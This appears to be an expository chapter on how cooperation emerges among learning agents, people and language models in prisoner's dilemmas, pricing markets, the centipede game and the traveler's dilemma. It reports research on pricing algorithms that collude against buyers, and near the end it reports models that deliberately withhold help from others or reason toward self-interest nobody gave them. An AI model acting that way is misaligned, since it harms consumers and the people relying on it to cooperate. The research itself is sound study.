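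In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner test language models that write programs to play these games for them and analyse the programs of others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that the models could also be part of the programs, with people writing prompts for the models to interpret. A model that reads an opponent's code or prompt usually predicts what the opponent will do without proving it. Two models could cooperate based on such predictions, but a misleading comment might fool them as it fooled Ann's FairBot. A model could avoid this by cooperating only after a separate proof checker had confirmed its prediction, provided that the opponent was a program the checker could reason about.

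## Learners that never reason about each other

FairBot cooperates only after it has proved that its opponent will cooperate with it. Much simpler agents can reach mutual cooperation by trial and error, without predicting the other player's moves or even knowing that there is another player.

### Repeating what was good enough

A satisficing player compares each payoff with an aspiration level, the score that counts as good enough. She repeats a move that met her aspiration and otherwise tends to switch. Suppose Ann and Ben play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each aspires to 1.5 points a round. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. They cooperate until Ben defects by accident.

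| Round | Ann | Ben | Points | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | Ann switches, Ben repeats |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both switch |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | Both repeat |

Ann defects in round two only because she is reacting to a bad score, though her defection looks like punishment. Ben gets 6 points over the three rounds, as he would have from steady cooperation, while Ann gets 3.

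Players who always switch when dissatisfied reach mutual cooperation within two rounds from any starting point. If each switches only half the time, they take eight rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, because both have to switch in the same round. If Ann switches alone, she gets nothing and soon goes back to defecting, while Ben gets 3 and has no reason to change.

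Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, study a more general version in which a good or bad result makes a move more or less likely next time. Players occasionally make random changes, and their aspirations must match their long-run average score. Mutual cooperation always meets these requirements in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection can too. If both players aspire to only 1 point, one accidental defection is enough to end mutual cooperation. The victim gets nothing and switches to defecting, and both players are then satisfied with 1 point each. To return to cooperation, both would have to cooperate by accident at the same time, since a player who cooperates alone gets nothing and switches back.

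Low aspirations can therefore keep players defecting, unless the aspirations also change. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) let aspirations follow experience slowly, with occasional random shifts, and proved that both players eventually cooperate most of the time. For example, Ann's aspiration might drift slightly above 1 while both are defecting. She then tries cooperating, which gives Ben 3 points and raises his aspiration too. Mutual defection now disappoints both players, so they can switch to cooperation together.

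Players' initial aspirations matter more in the model in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001). Players can settle on any efficient outcome that gives both more than they could secure alone, or on an equilibrium in which neither would be hurt if the other changed moves. Mutual cooperation is an outcome of the first kind and mutual defection of the second, and players can reach each from a range of initial aspirations.

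People may start with aspirations in the right range. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, fitted a related model to an earlier experiment and estimated that people aspired to a payoff between those from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Large groups are a harder case because, as Bendor and colleagues point out, the coordination needed to restore cooperation after a defection grows exponentially with the number of players. If ten dissatisfied players each switched half the time, all ten would switch together only once in 1,024 rounds on average.

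### Repeating a change that paid

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, study an even simpler rule, in which each player repeats a change that raised their profit and reverses one that lowered it. They report that this rule leads to cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player chooses a probability of cooperating and changes it in small steps.

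With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who raises their probability of cooperating by one percentage point loses 0.01 expected points and gives the other player 0.02. If both players raise their probabilities, each gains 0.01 and raises it again. If Ann raises hers while Ben lowers his, she loses 0.03 and reverses, while he gains 0.03 and continues. Both then lower their probabilities and lose 0.01 each, so both switch to raising them.

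Their main result concerns two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose each firm earns 120 minus the total output on every unit it sells. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If both cut production to 39 units, each earns 39 × 42 = 1,638, whereas a firm that cut alone would earn only 39 × 41 = 1,599. Because their profits rose, both cut again. The cuts continue until each firm makes 30 units and earns 1,800, the most each can earn when they produce equal amounts. At 29 units each earns 1,798, so they turn back and then hover around 30.

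The firms don't have to start out moving in the same direction. If one produces a unit more and the other a unit less, the price stays the same, so the first earns more and continues while the second earns less and reverses. When both are cutting output, the smaller firm gains less from the rising price and is usually the first to start expanding again, which narrows the gap between their outputs. Huck and colleagues proved that two firms end up colluding if they occasionally move in a random direction, and found the same result in simulations with up to ten firms.

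The rule correctly predicted the direction of 80 per cent of the changes people made in an earlier experiment, but total output was far from the collusive level. People mostly changed their output by more than one unit at a time, and the theory requires every firm to follow the rule.

### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) ask what a learner with limited computing power must do to count as rational. They want a standard that makes sense for problems like Savage's bet on a remote digit of π. Some pairs of agents that meet this standard cooperate.

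The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then sees what it actually gets, but not what the other options would have paid. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The list might include every hypothesis that a computer could work out within a certain time. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

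- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can either take a sure reward of 0.6 or bet on a binary digit of π, which gives a reward of 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis "take the sure reward and get 0.6" is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually estimate its reward to be at least 0.6. Because it can't overestimate, it must also earn that much. If it can't predict the digits, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure reward almost every time.

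Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the option, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner then pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that bids 3 and earns 1 loses 2 from its account, so it can't keep winning by promising too much.

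Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. Its allowances add up without limit over time, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, and this total limits how far the agent can overestimate. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do.

### How two such agents can cooperate

These agents try to maximise only the current reward, so they don't cooperate for the sake of later rounds. Even so, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that some pairs cooperate almost all the time. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee with a single fixed move, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will converge to a pattern as close to it as we like. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies because it gives each player more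 than the 1 point they can guarantee by defecting.

This seems impossible at first, because the hypothesis "defect and earn 3" promises more than cooperation gives, so the agents have to keep testing it. The proof arranges for the tests to go badly. Suppose Ann and Ben share a random signal that tells them which kind of round they are in:

| Share of rounds | Ann | Ben | Who is testing | Points |
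|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody | 2, 2 |
| 1% | Cooperates | Defects | Ann | 0, 3 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | Ann | 1, 1 |
| 1% | Defects | Cooperates | Ben | 3, 0 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | Ben | 1, 1 |

Each player averages 1.97 points and always estimates 1.5, so neither overestimates. Whenever Ann tests the hypothesis that defecting earns 3 points, Ben defects too, and she gets 1. Over 10,000 rounds, she tests it about 100 times and earns about 200 points less in total than it predicts, so she can keep rejecting it forever.

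Defecting would have given her the 3 points in 96 per cent of rounds, but she never defects in those rounds. She gets 3 when Ben is testing cooperation, but the coverage condition lets her leave those rounds out of the hypothesis's record. "Cooperate and earn 2" is almost exactly true of her usual experience, but it also fails its tests, because Ben defects whenever she tests it.

The hypotheses must also be unable to predict the signal. Otherwise one of them could promise 3 points only in the ordinary rounds, and Ann would have no failed tests to justify rejecting it. The agents judge an option by the rewards that have come with it, so they generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. A causal decision theorist would say that Ann's tests mislead her about what defecting would achieve in an ordinary round.

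Theorem 5 shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. Some other pairs that meet the same two conditions take turns exploiting each other and average about 1.5 points each, and others do barely better than mutual defection.

### Learners that minimise regret

A more common standard for learners is low regret. A learner's regret is how many more points it would have scored by always playing the single best move against its opponent's actual moves. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each act of cooperation adds exactly 1 point of regret. So if a learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the share of rounds in which it cooperates must also shrink to zero.

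After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, each player has 200 points and a regret of 100. After 100 rounds of mutual defection, each has 100 points and no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues think it would be wrong to require rational agents to minimise regret, because an agent can get less by minimising it. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on how likely the agent is to choose the first of two options. An agent that always chooses the first option gets 0.75 but could have had 1 from the second, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always chooses the second option gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have given it the same reward.

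Minimising regret is less reliable at preventing cooperation when the players have more than two moves. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that sellers who minimise this kind of regret can still keep prices high. They can't if they minimise internal regret, which measures how much more they would have earned by replacing one price with another whenever they charged it. The same is true of any learners that almost never make moves ruled out by repeated elimination, which removes every move that is worse than some other move whatever the opponent does, then repeats this with the remaining moves.

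### Pricing algorithms

When sellers cooperate with each other, buyers pay higher prices. Charging a high price corresponds to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and undercutting a rival corresponds to defecting. Many of the experiments use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated value of each move in each situation, counting both immediate and later rewards. After each move, the program shifts the entry for that move and situation towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best move in the new situation. It usually makes the move with the highest entry but sometimes tries another.

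In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices based on both sellers' previous prices. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for one period, the rival lowered its price too, and then both returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish undercutting.

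Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found prices about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program undercut the other, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs. But when they turned learning off and forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. A program that was punishing undercutting would have no obvious reason to respond to a price increase this way.

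They also calculated each program's best reply to its partner's fixed strategy. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best deviation raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The high prices lasted because the programs hadn't discovered this deviation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the gap between their prices and the competitive level shrank by 80 per cent, so each program had learned a strategy that worked with its own partner but not with others.

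Programs can keep prices high without being able to retaliate. In 2021 Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied pricing algorithms that ignore rivals' prices. If the results of price experiments contain little random variation, the algorithms can end up trying high and low prices at the same times. Each algorithm's estimate of the profit from a high price then depends on its rival also charging one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program whose price always matches its rival's earns 2 points from a high price and 1 from a low one. If the two sellers set prices independently and each charged the high price half the time, the program would average 1 point from the high price and 2 from the low one.

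In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where competing stations had also adopted them. This result is consistent with collusion but doesn't show whether the algorithms punish undercutting.

### Learning to cooperate with a copy

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner can go from constant defection to cooperation when it plays against itself. Both players use the same Q-table and remember only the previous round. The result requires starting values that overestimate what defection will bring.

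Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a point in the next round is worth 0.6 of a point now. Constant mutual defection is then worth 2.5 and constant mutual cooperation 7.5. The table's initial values after mutual defection are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. The players start by defecting and don't explore.

1. Both keep defecting and get 1 point a round, so the first of these values falls from 5 towards 2.5. Once it drops below 4, they cooperate after mutual defection.
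2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards about 4.4. Once it drops below 6, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
3. They cooperate from then on, and the value of doing so rises from 6 towards 7.5.

The high starting values work like an aspiration level that the payoff from defection falls short of. Both players share one table and never explore, so they always make the same move. The learner therefore compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, as Ann did in her first game with Ben.

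The resulting strategy, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects. Satisficing players make the same moves if they aspire to a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In this example, the threat to defect after a mismatch was already in the starting table, and the learner never had occasion to revise it. The threat still deters defection, because a player who defects once gets 4, 1 and 3 points in the next three rounds instead of 3, 3 and 3. With later points discounted, the first two rounds are worth 4.6 instead of 4.8, which leaves the player worse off. If the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, a single defection would benefit anyone who valued later points even slightly less than immediate ones.

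Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore occasionally and change their estimates slowly. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared when the learners explored 20 per cent of the time. The proof doesn't cover players with separate tables, though earlier simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn suggest that they also cooperate most of the time. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) credits the same researchers with finding that random fluctuations in learning roughly double the frequency of cooperation.

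### Meeting a better learner

Most of these learners are limited but not mistaken. A satisficing player has no beliefs about its opponent that could be false, and a self-play learner that reaches Pavlov may be using an equilibrium strategy. Hansen, Misra and Pai's algorithms, however, wrongly treat profits as depending only on their own price, when they also depend on the competitor's.

Better feedback can remove the cooperation. John Asker and colleagues studied pricing programs that took only current profit into account and updated their estimates for every price, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Prices fell to the competitive level. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in an earlier version of *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, modelled firms that changed their output in proportion to how much profit had changed per unit of output. In the cases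 they calculated, the firms ended up at the competitive Nash equilibrium. With the numbers used above, each firm would lose 200 by learning this way. Bendor and colleagues suggest that a low degree of rationality may favour cooperation among players who care only about current payoffs.

Boundedly rational inductive agents could keep cooperating even if they had more hypotheses to test, since Theorem 5 holds for any lists of hypotheses. Their cooperation would be at risk if Ann tried defecting in ordinary rounds, when Ben was cooperating.

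An opponent who understands a satisficing player can exploit her by always defecting. If Ann aspires to 1.5 points and always switches when dissatisfied, she alternates between cooperating, which earns her nothing, and defecting, which earns her 1 point. She averages 0.5 points and the defector averages 2, no more than he would get from mutual cooperation. If exploiting a cooperator earned him 4 points instead of 3, he would average 2.5. Once her aspiration fell to 1 or below, she would be satisfied with defecting and the exploitation would stop.

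In Huck and colleagues' market, a firm can profit by changing its output in larger steps. In their simulations, a firm whose steps are twice as large as its rival's ends up producing twice as much, while total output stays at the level that maximises joint profit. With the numbers above, the firm with larger steps would make 40 units and earn 2,400, and its rival would make 20 and earn 1,200.

Boundedly rational inductive agents average at least 1 point in the long run if their hypotheses include "defect and earn 1", which gives them some protection. But some pairs settle close to a pattern in which both cooperate 60 per cent of the time and Ben defects while Ann cooperates the rest of the time, so she averages 1.2 points and he averages 2.4. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich modified a satisficing rule so that it does well against a copy of itself and is secure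 against other opponents, while still needing little memory or reasoning.

A different kind of learner can also disrupt cooperation without exploiting anyone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes an experiment that paired a trained Q-learner with a language model in a pricing game. Two language models had reached lasting high prices after an average of 195 rounds, but the mixed pair never did, whether or not the Q-learner kept learning.

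## Stronger and weaker reasoners compared

Experimenters can compare players who reason well with players who reason less well, or give the same players more or less time to think. Better reasoning ends cooperation in some of these experiments and increases it in others. The effect depends largely on whether cooperation is an equilibrium of the game and on what the players believe about how others reason.

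### Chess players in the centipede game

In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. Each pass doubles the total payoff, but if the other player stops on the next turn, the player who passed gets less than they would have by stopping. The table gives the dollar payoffs in the version that economists have tested on chess players.

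| Turn | Who decides | Ann gets if the game stops here | Ben gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Ann | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Ben | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | Ann | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Ben | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 |

On turn 6, Ben gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so he stops. Ann expects this on turn 5 and stops to get $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn, so Ann stops on turn 1, when she gets $4 and Ben gets $1. She does so in every Nash equilibrium.

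But Ann should pass if she thinks Ben is reasonably likely to pass too. If she passes on turn 1 and plans to stop on turn 3, she gets $2 if Ben stops on turn 2 and $16 if he passes. Her expected payoff is higher than the certain $4 from stopping on turn 1 if the chance that Ben passes is more than 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

Chess players are used to working out moves in advance. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game, and 69 per cent of them stopped on the first turn, including all 26 grandmasters who moved first. Only 3 per cent of laboratory games between students ended on the first turn, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). The working-paper version, *Field Centipedes*, reports that students stopped immediately about ten times as often when they faced chess players. These students were no better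 at backward induction than the others, but they had reason to expect that their opponents would stop.

*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) used the same field design with 206 players at two American chess tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9 per cent of games ended on the first turn, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first ended the game then. Nearly 45 per cent of games reached turn 5. Of the players who reached turn 6, 37 per cent passed, which cost them $64 and gave their opponents an extra $224.

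Levitt and colleagues also tested whether their players could do backward induction. In their race game, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. One player gains only what the other loses, so kindness and trust don't matter. In 57 per cent of pairs, one player reached 10 and then every later multiple of 10. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13 per cent of pairs solved the game from the first move.

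Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped on the first turn. Players who showed no skill in the races passed about as often as these fifteen, so poor backward induction doesn't explain the passing. First movers who passed on turn 1 also earned more, averaging $44.85 instead of the $4 they would have got by stopping.

It is hard to say why the two experiments disagree. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing other chess players. Levitt and colleagues didn't tell theirs, though they think the players probably assumed it. They suggest that their players were used to cooperating, because tournament players often agree to draws or share prize money. One grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy, but his opponent was a friend he could trust.

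Players in both experiments may have reasoned correctly from different expectations. About 90 per cent of the second movers in Levitt and colleagues' experiment passed, far more than the 14 per cent needed to make passing worthwhile. Passing can be the better choice even when most second movers stop. If 69 per cent of them stopped on turn 2, Ann would average $6.34 by passing and then stopping on turn 3. The players who stopped at once must either have expected more than six in seven opponents to stop on turn 2 or have followed the backward induction argument without asking whether their opponents would.

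### Game theorists in the traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the traveler's dilemma in 1994 and describes it in his Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers. The manager asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without consulting the other. If the claims match, both travellers get that amount. If they differ, the traveller who claimed less gets the lower amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower amount minus $2.

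The table shows a smaller version with claims from 2 to 5. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben claims 5 | Ben claims 4 | Ben claims 3 | Ben claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims 5** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann claims 4** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann claims 3** | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann claims 2** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Claiming 4 is never worse than claiming 5 and is sometimes better. Once both players rule out 5, the same is true of 3 compared with 4, and then of 2 compared with 3. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, even when claims can go up to 100. If the only possible claims are 2 and 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

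Unlike defection in a prisoner's dilemma, a claim of 2 is not always the best reply. If Ben claims 100, Ann gets $101 by claiming 99 and only $4 by claiming 2. A sound player therefore has to estimate what the other will claim, and a low claim makes sense only if the other's is likely to be low too.

Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, had members of the Game Theory Society play the full game. According to the results in Scientific American, 51 members entered, nearly all of them professional game theorists, and each played against the other 50. Forty-five chose a single number. Of these, three claimed 2, ten claimed 100, and 23 claimed between 95 and 99. The prize winner averaged $85 a game and received $1,700, twenty times that average. Someone who claimed 2 could not have averaged more than $4.

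Becker and colleagues also asked the entrants what they expected others to claim, and very few expected the equilibrium. They suggest analysing the contest as a game in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face. On that analysis, most of the entries are reasonable, but a claim of 2 is not. The ten claims of 100 are harder to defend if the entrants wanted only money, because claiming 99 never earns less than claiming 100 and earns more against anyone who claims 99 or 100. Basu suggests that some people don't want to let the other traveller down to gain a dollar.

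Experience and the size of the penalty also affect the claims. In a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, students made claims between 80 and 200 cents. The average claim was 180 cents when the bonus and penalty were 5 cents, and 120 when they were 80 cents, although the equilibrium claim is 80 cents in both cases. When students played repeatedly, claims fell towards the equilibrium with a large penalty but rose towards 200 cents with a small one.

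Thinking for longer didn't lead people to the equilibrium in Rubinstein's online version of the Traveler's Dilemma. About 2,500 people played it without payment between 2002 and 2004. They could claim from 180 to 300, with a bonus and penalty of 5. Fifty-five per cent claimed 300, and fewer than one in seven claimed the equilibrium amount of 180. People who claimed between 295 and 299 took an average of 96 seconds, compared with about 70 for those who claimed 300 or anything from 181 to 294. Rubinstein suggests that this slower group was reasoning strategically, but they seem to have stopped after a few steps.

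In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use a similar game to show that players can share almost the same goal and still do badly. Two AI agents provide a service that is only as good as the worse of their contributions. Each cares mostly about overall quality but slightly prefers to contribute less than the other, so the only equilibrium is the lowest possible quality. The experiments with people suggest that actual players might do better if they expected each other not to reason all the way to that equilibrium.

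### Quick and slow decisions

Researchers can also study reasoning by changing how long people think. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had groups of four play a public goods game. Each player could contribute money to a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. Players therefore got back only 50 cents of each dollar they contributed, but everyone gained if everyone contributed. People who decided faster contributed more. The researchers concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Other researchers have disputed this interpretation, as Li and Shirado (2025) point out in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

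People who decide quickly may differ from slow deciders in other ways, so a stronger test randomly assigns people to decide within ten seconds or to wait. Twenty-one laboratories repeated this test for a 2017 report. Among everyone assigned, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. Among only those who followed the time rules, people under pressure contributed about 10 points more. This larger difference is poor evidence that haste causes cooperation, because roughly two-thirds of the people under pressure missed the deadline, and the third who met it may have been unusually cooperative to begin with.

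Reviews of the wider literature have also reached different conclusions. In 2016 Rand combined 67 studies that had encouraged either intuition or deliberation. Intuition raised cooperation by 17.3 per cent when cooperating was against the player's interests, but had no clear effect when cooperating could benefit the player. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a smaller overall effect. They found no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion. Asking people to follow their feelings may both reduce their reasoning and suggest that the experimenter wants them to be generous.

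Rand's distinction between the two kinds of situation is still useful because deliberation should have different effects in them. A player who thinks carefully about a single prisoner's dilemma may notice that defection always gives a higher payoff. In a game where cooperation can give the higher payoff, the player may instead find a reason to cooperate. The stag hunt experiment by Belloc and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern well, since time pressure increased cooperation even though mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, albeit a risky one.

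### Intelligence in single and repeated games

In a 2013 study, Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine gave people a non-verbal intelligence test and a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. People who scored higher on the intelligence test were less likely to cooperate, a finding that Nobandegani and colleagues explain with their sampling model.

In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found the opposite in repeated games. They separated people into groups with higher and lower scores on an intelligence test, then had the members of each group play prisoner's dilemmas with one another. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another. The payoffs were 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 48 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. Over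 time, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the others.

Cooperation is an equilibrium of this game, which lasts four rounds on average. If Ben cooperates until Ann defects and defects from then on, Ann can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points from always cooperating and 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 from always defecting. In a single round, defecting would earn her 2 more points than cooperating if Ben cooperated and 13 more if he defected. An able player who wants points therefore has a reason to defect in the single-round game and to cooperate in the repeated one.

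Mistakes also do more damage in repeated games. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects by mistake after Ben has cooperated. Ben defects in the next round while Ann returns to cooperating, and they keep alternating this way. Each averages 31 points a round instead of 48. Proto and colleagues attribute the difference between their groups largely to mistakes of this sort, such as failing to return a partner's cooperation. These small mistakes were more common in the less intelligent groups, and their effects built up over time.

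When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others. This suggests that the more intelligent players were responding to how much cooperation was worth, rather than simply being kinder. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. It seems to help players sustain cooperation once enough of them have tried it.

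### Language models in single games

Researchers can vary reasoning more directly in language models than in people. Many recent models can write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and some let the user turn this reasoning on or off. Li and Shirado compared four models that answer directly with four related models or settings that reason first. Each model or setting played each game 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, who received double. The possible payoffs were therefore 300, 200, 100 and 0, or 100 times Ann and Ben's payoffs. The public goods game used groups of four and doubled contributions, as in the 2012 experiment.

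The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: without | Prisoner's dilemma: with | Public goods: without | Public goods: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

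Cooperation fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. Turning on reasoning within a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 percentage points. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason in steps about the public goods game, its cooperation fell from 96 per cent with no steps to 33 per cent with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount.

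It isn't clear that the models that defected were reasoning better. Li and Shirado's instructions did not ask them to earn as many points as possible. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with ensuring its self-interest, a goal nobody had given it. In these games, a player should defect if it wants only points for itself and contribute if it wants the group to do well. Reasoning may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how well it pursued that goal.

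### Language models in repeated games

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But GPT-4o's cooperation declined in response, so groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

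In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of each model play a longer public goods game of 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Contributions grew by 60 per cent and were then shared equally within each group. The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never contributed 5 or fewer. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of its choices.

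The results for o3-mini, which can reason with low, medium or high effort, show the opposite pattern. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure is uncertain because the high setting had only one run. At high effort, the model earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that players would get if nobody contributed or punished anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that this setting used more punishment relative to rewards than any other, and each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished.

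Tests of newer models in 2026 show no simple decline in cooperation as models improve. In April, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in games they knew would last ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in opponents may explain part of this gap, because the largest models faced only fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other. Extended reasoning made little difference where Affonso could compare two versions of one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 per cent, while both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39 and 40 per cent of the time. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than whether it used extended reasoning.

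The newer models also treated the last round differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than 54 per cent of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 57 per cent of tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing tit-for-tat for ten rounds gets 32 points by defecting only in the last round, 30 by always cooperating, and 14 by always defecting.

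de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, reported similar variety in October. They compared three older models with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in prisoner's dilemmas of 20 rounds. The reasoning models paid attention mainly to how the opponent played and to its reputation. Some kept cooperating to the end, while others regularly defected in the last round. de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. The newer models cooperated there almost every time, but the older ones did not. The older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was therefore a poor sign that they understood when cooperation pays.

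More reasoning can also go wrong when a model misjudges what kind of game it is playing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) describes models that failed to help each other even though they would have lost nothing by it. The researchers examined 8,807 private thoughts the models wrote before acting, and concluded that some had withheld help deliberately. The model o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining, though these were useless in a task where all the models had the same objective. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld help on purpose but did badly because it lacked the skill to do the task.

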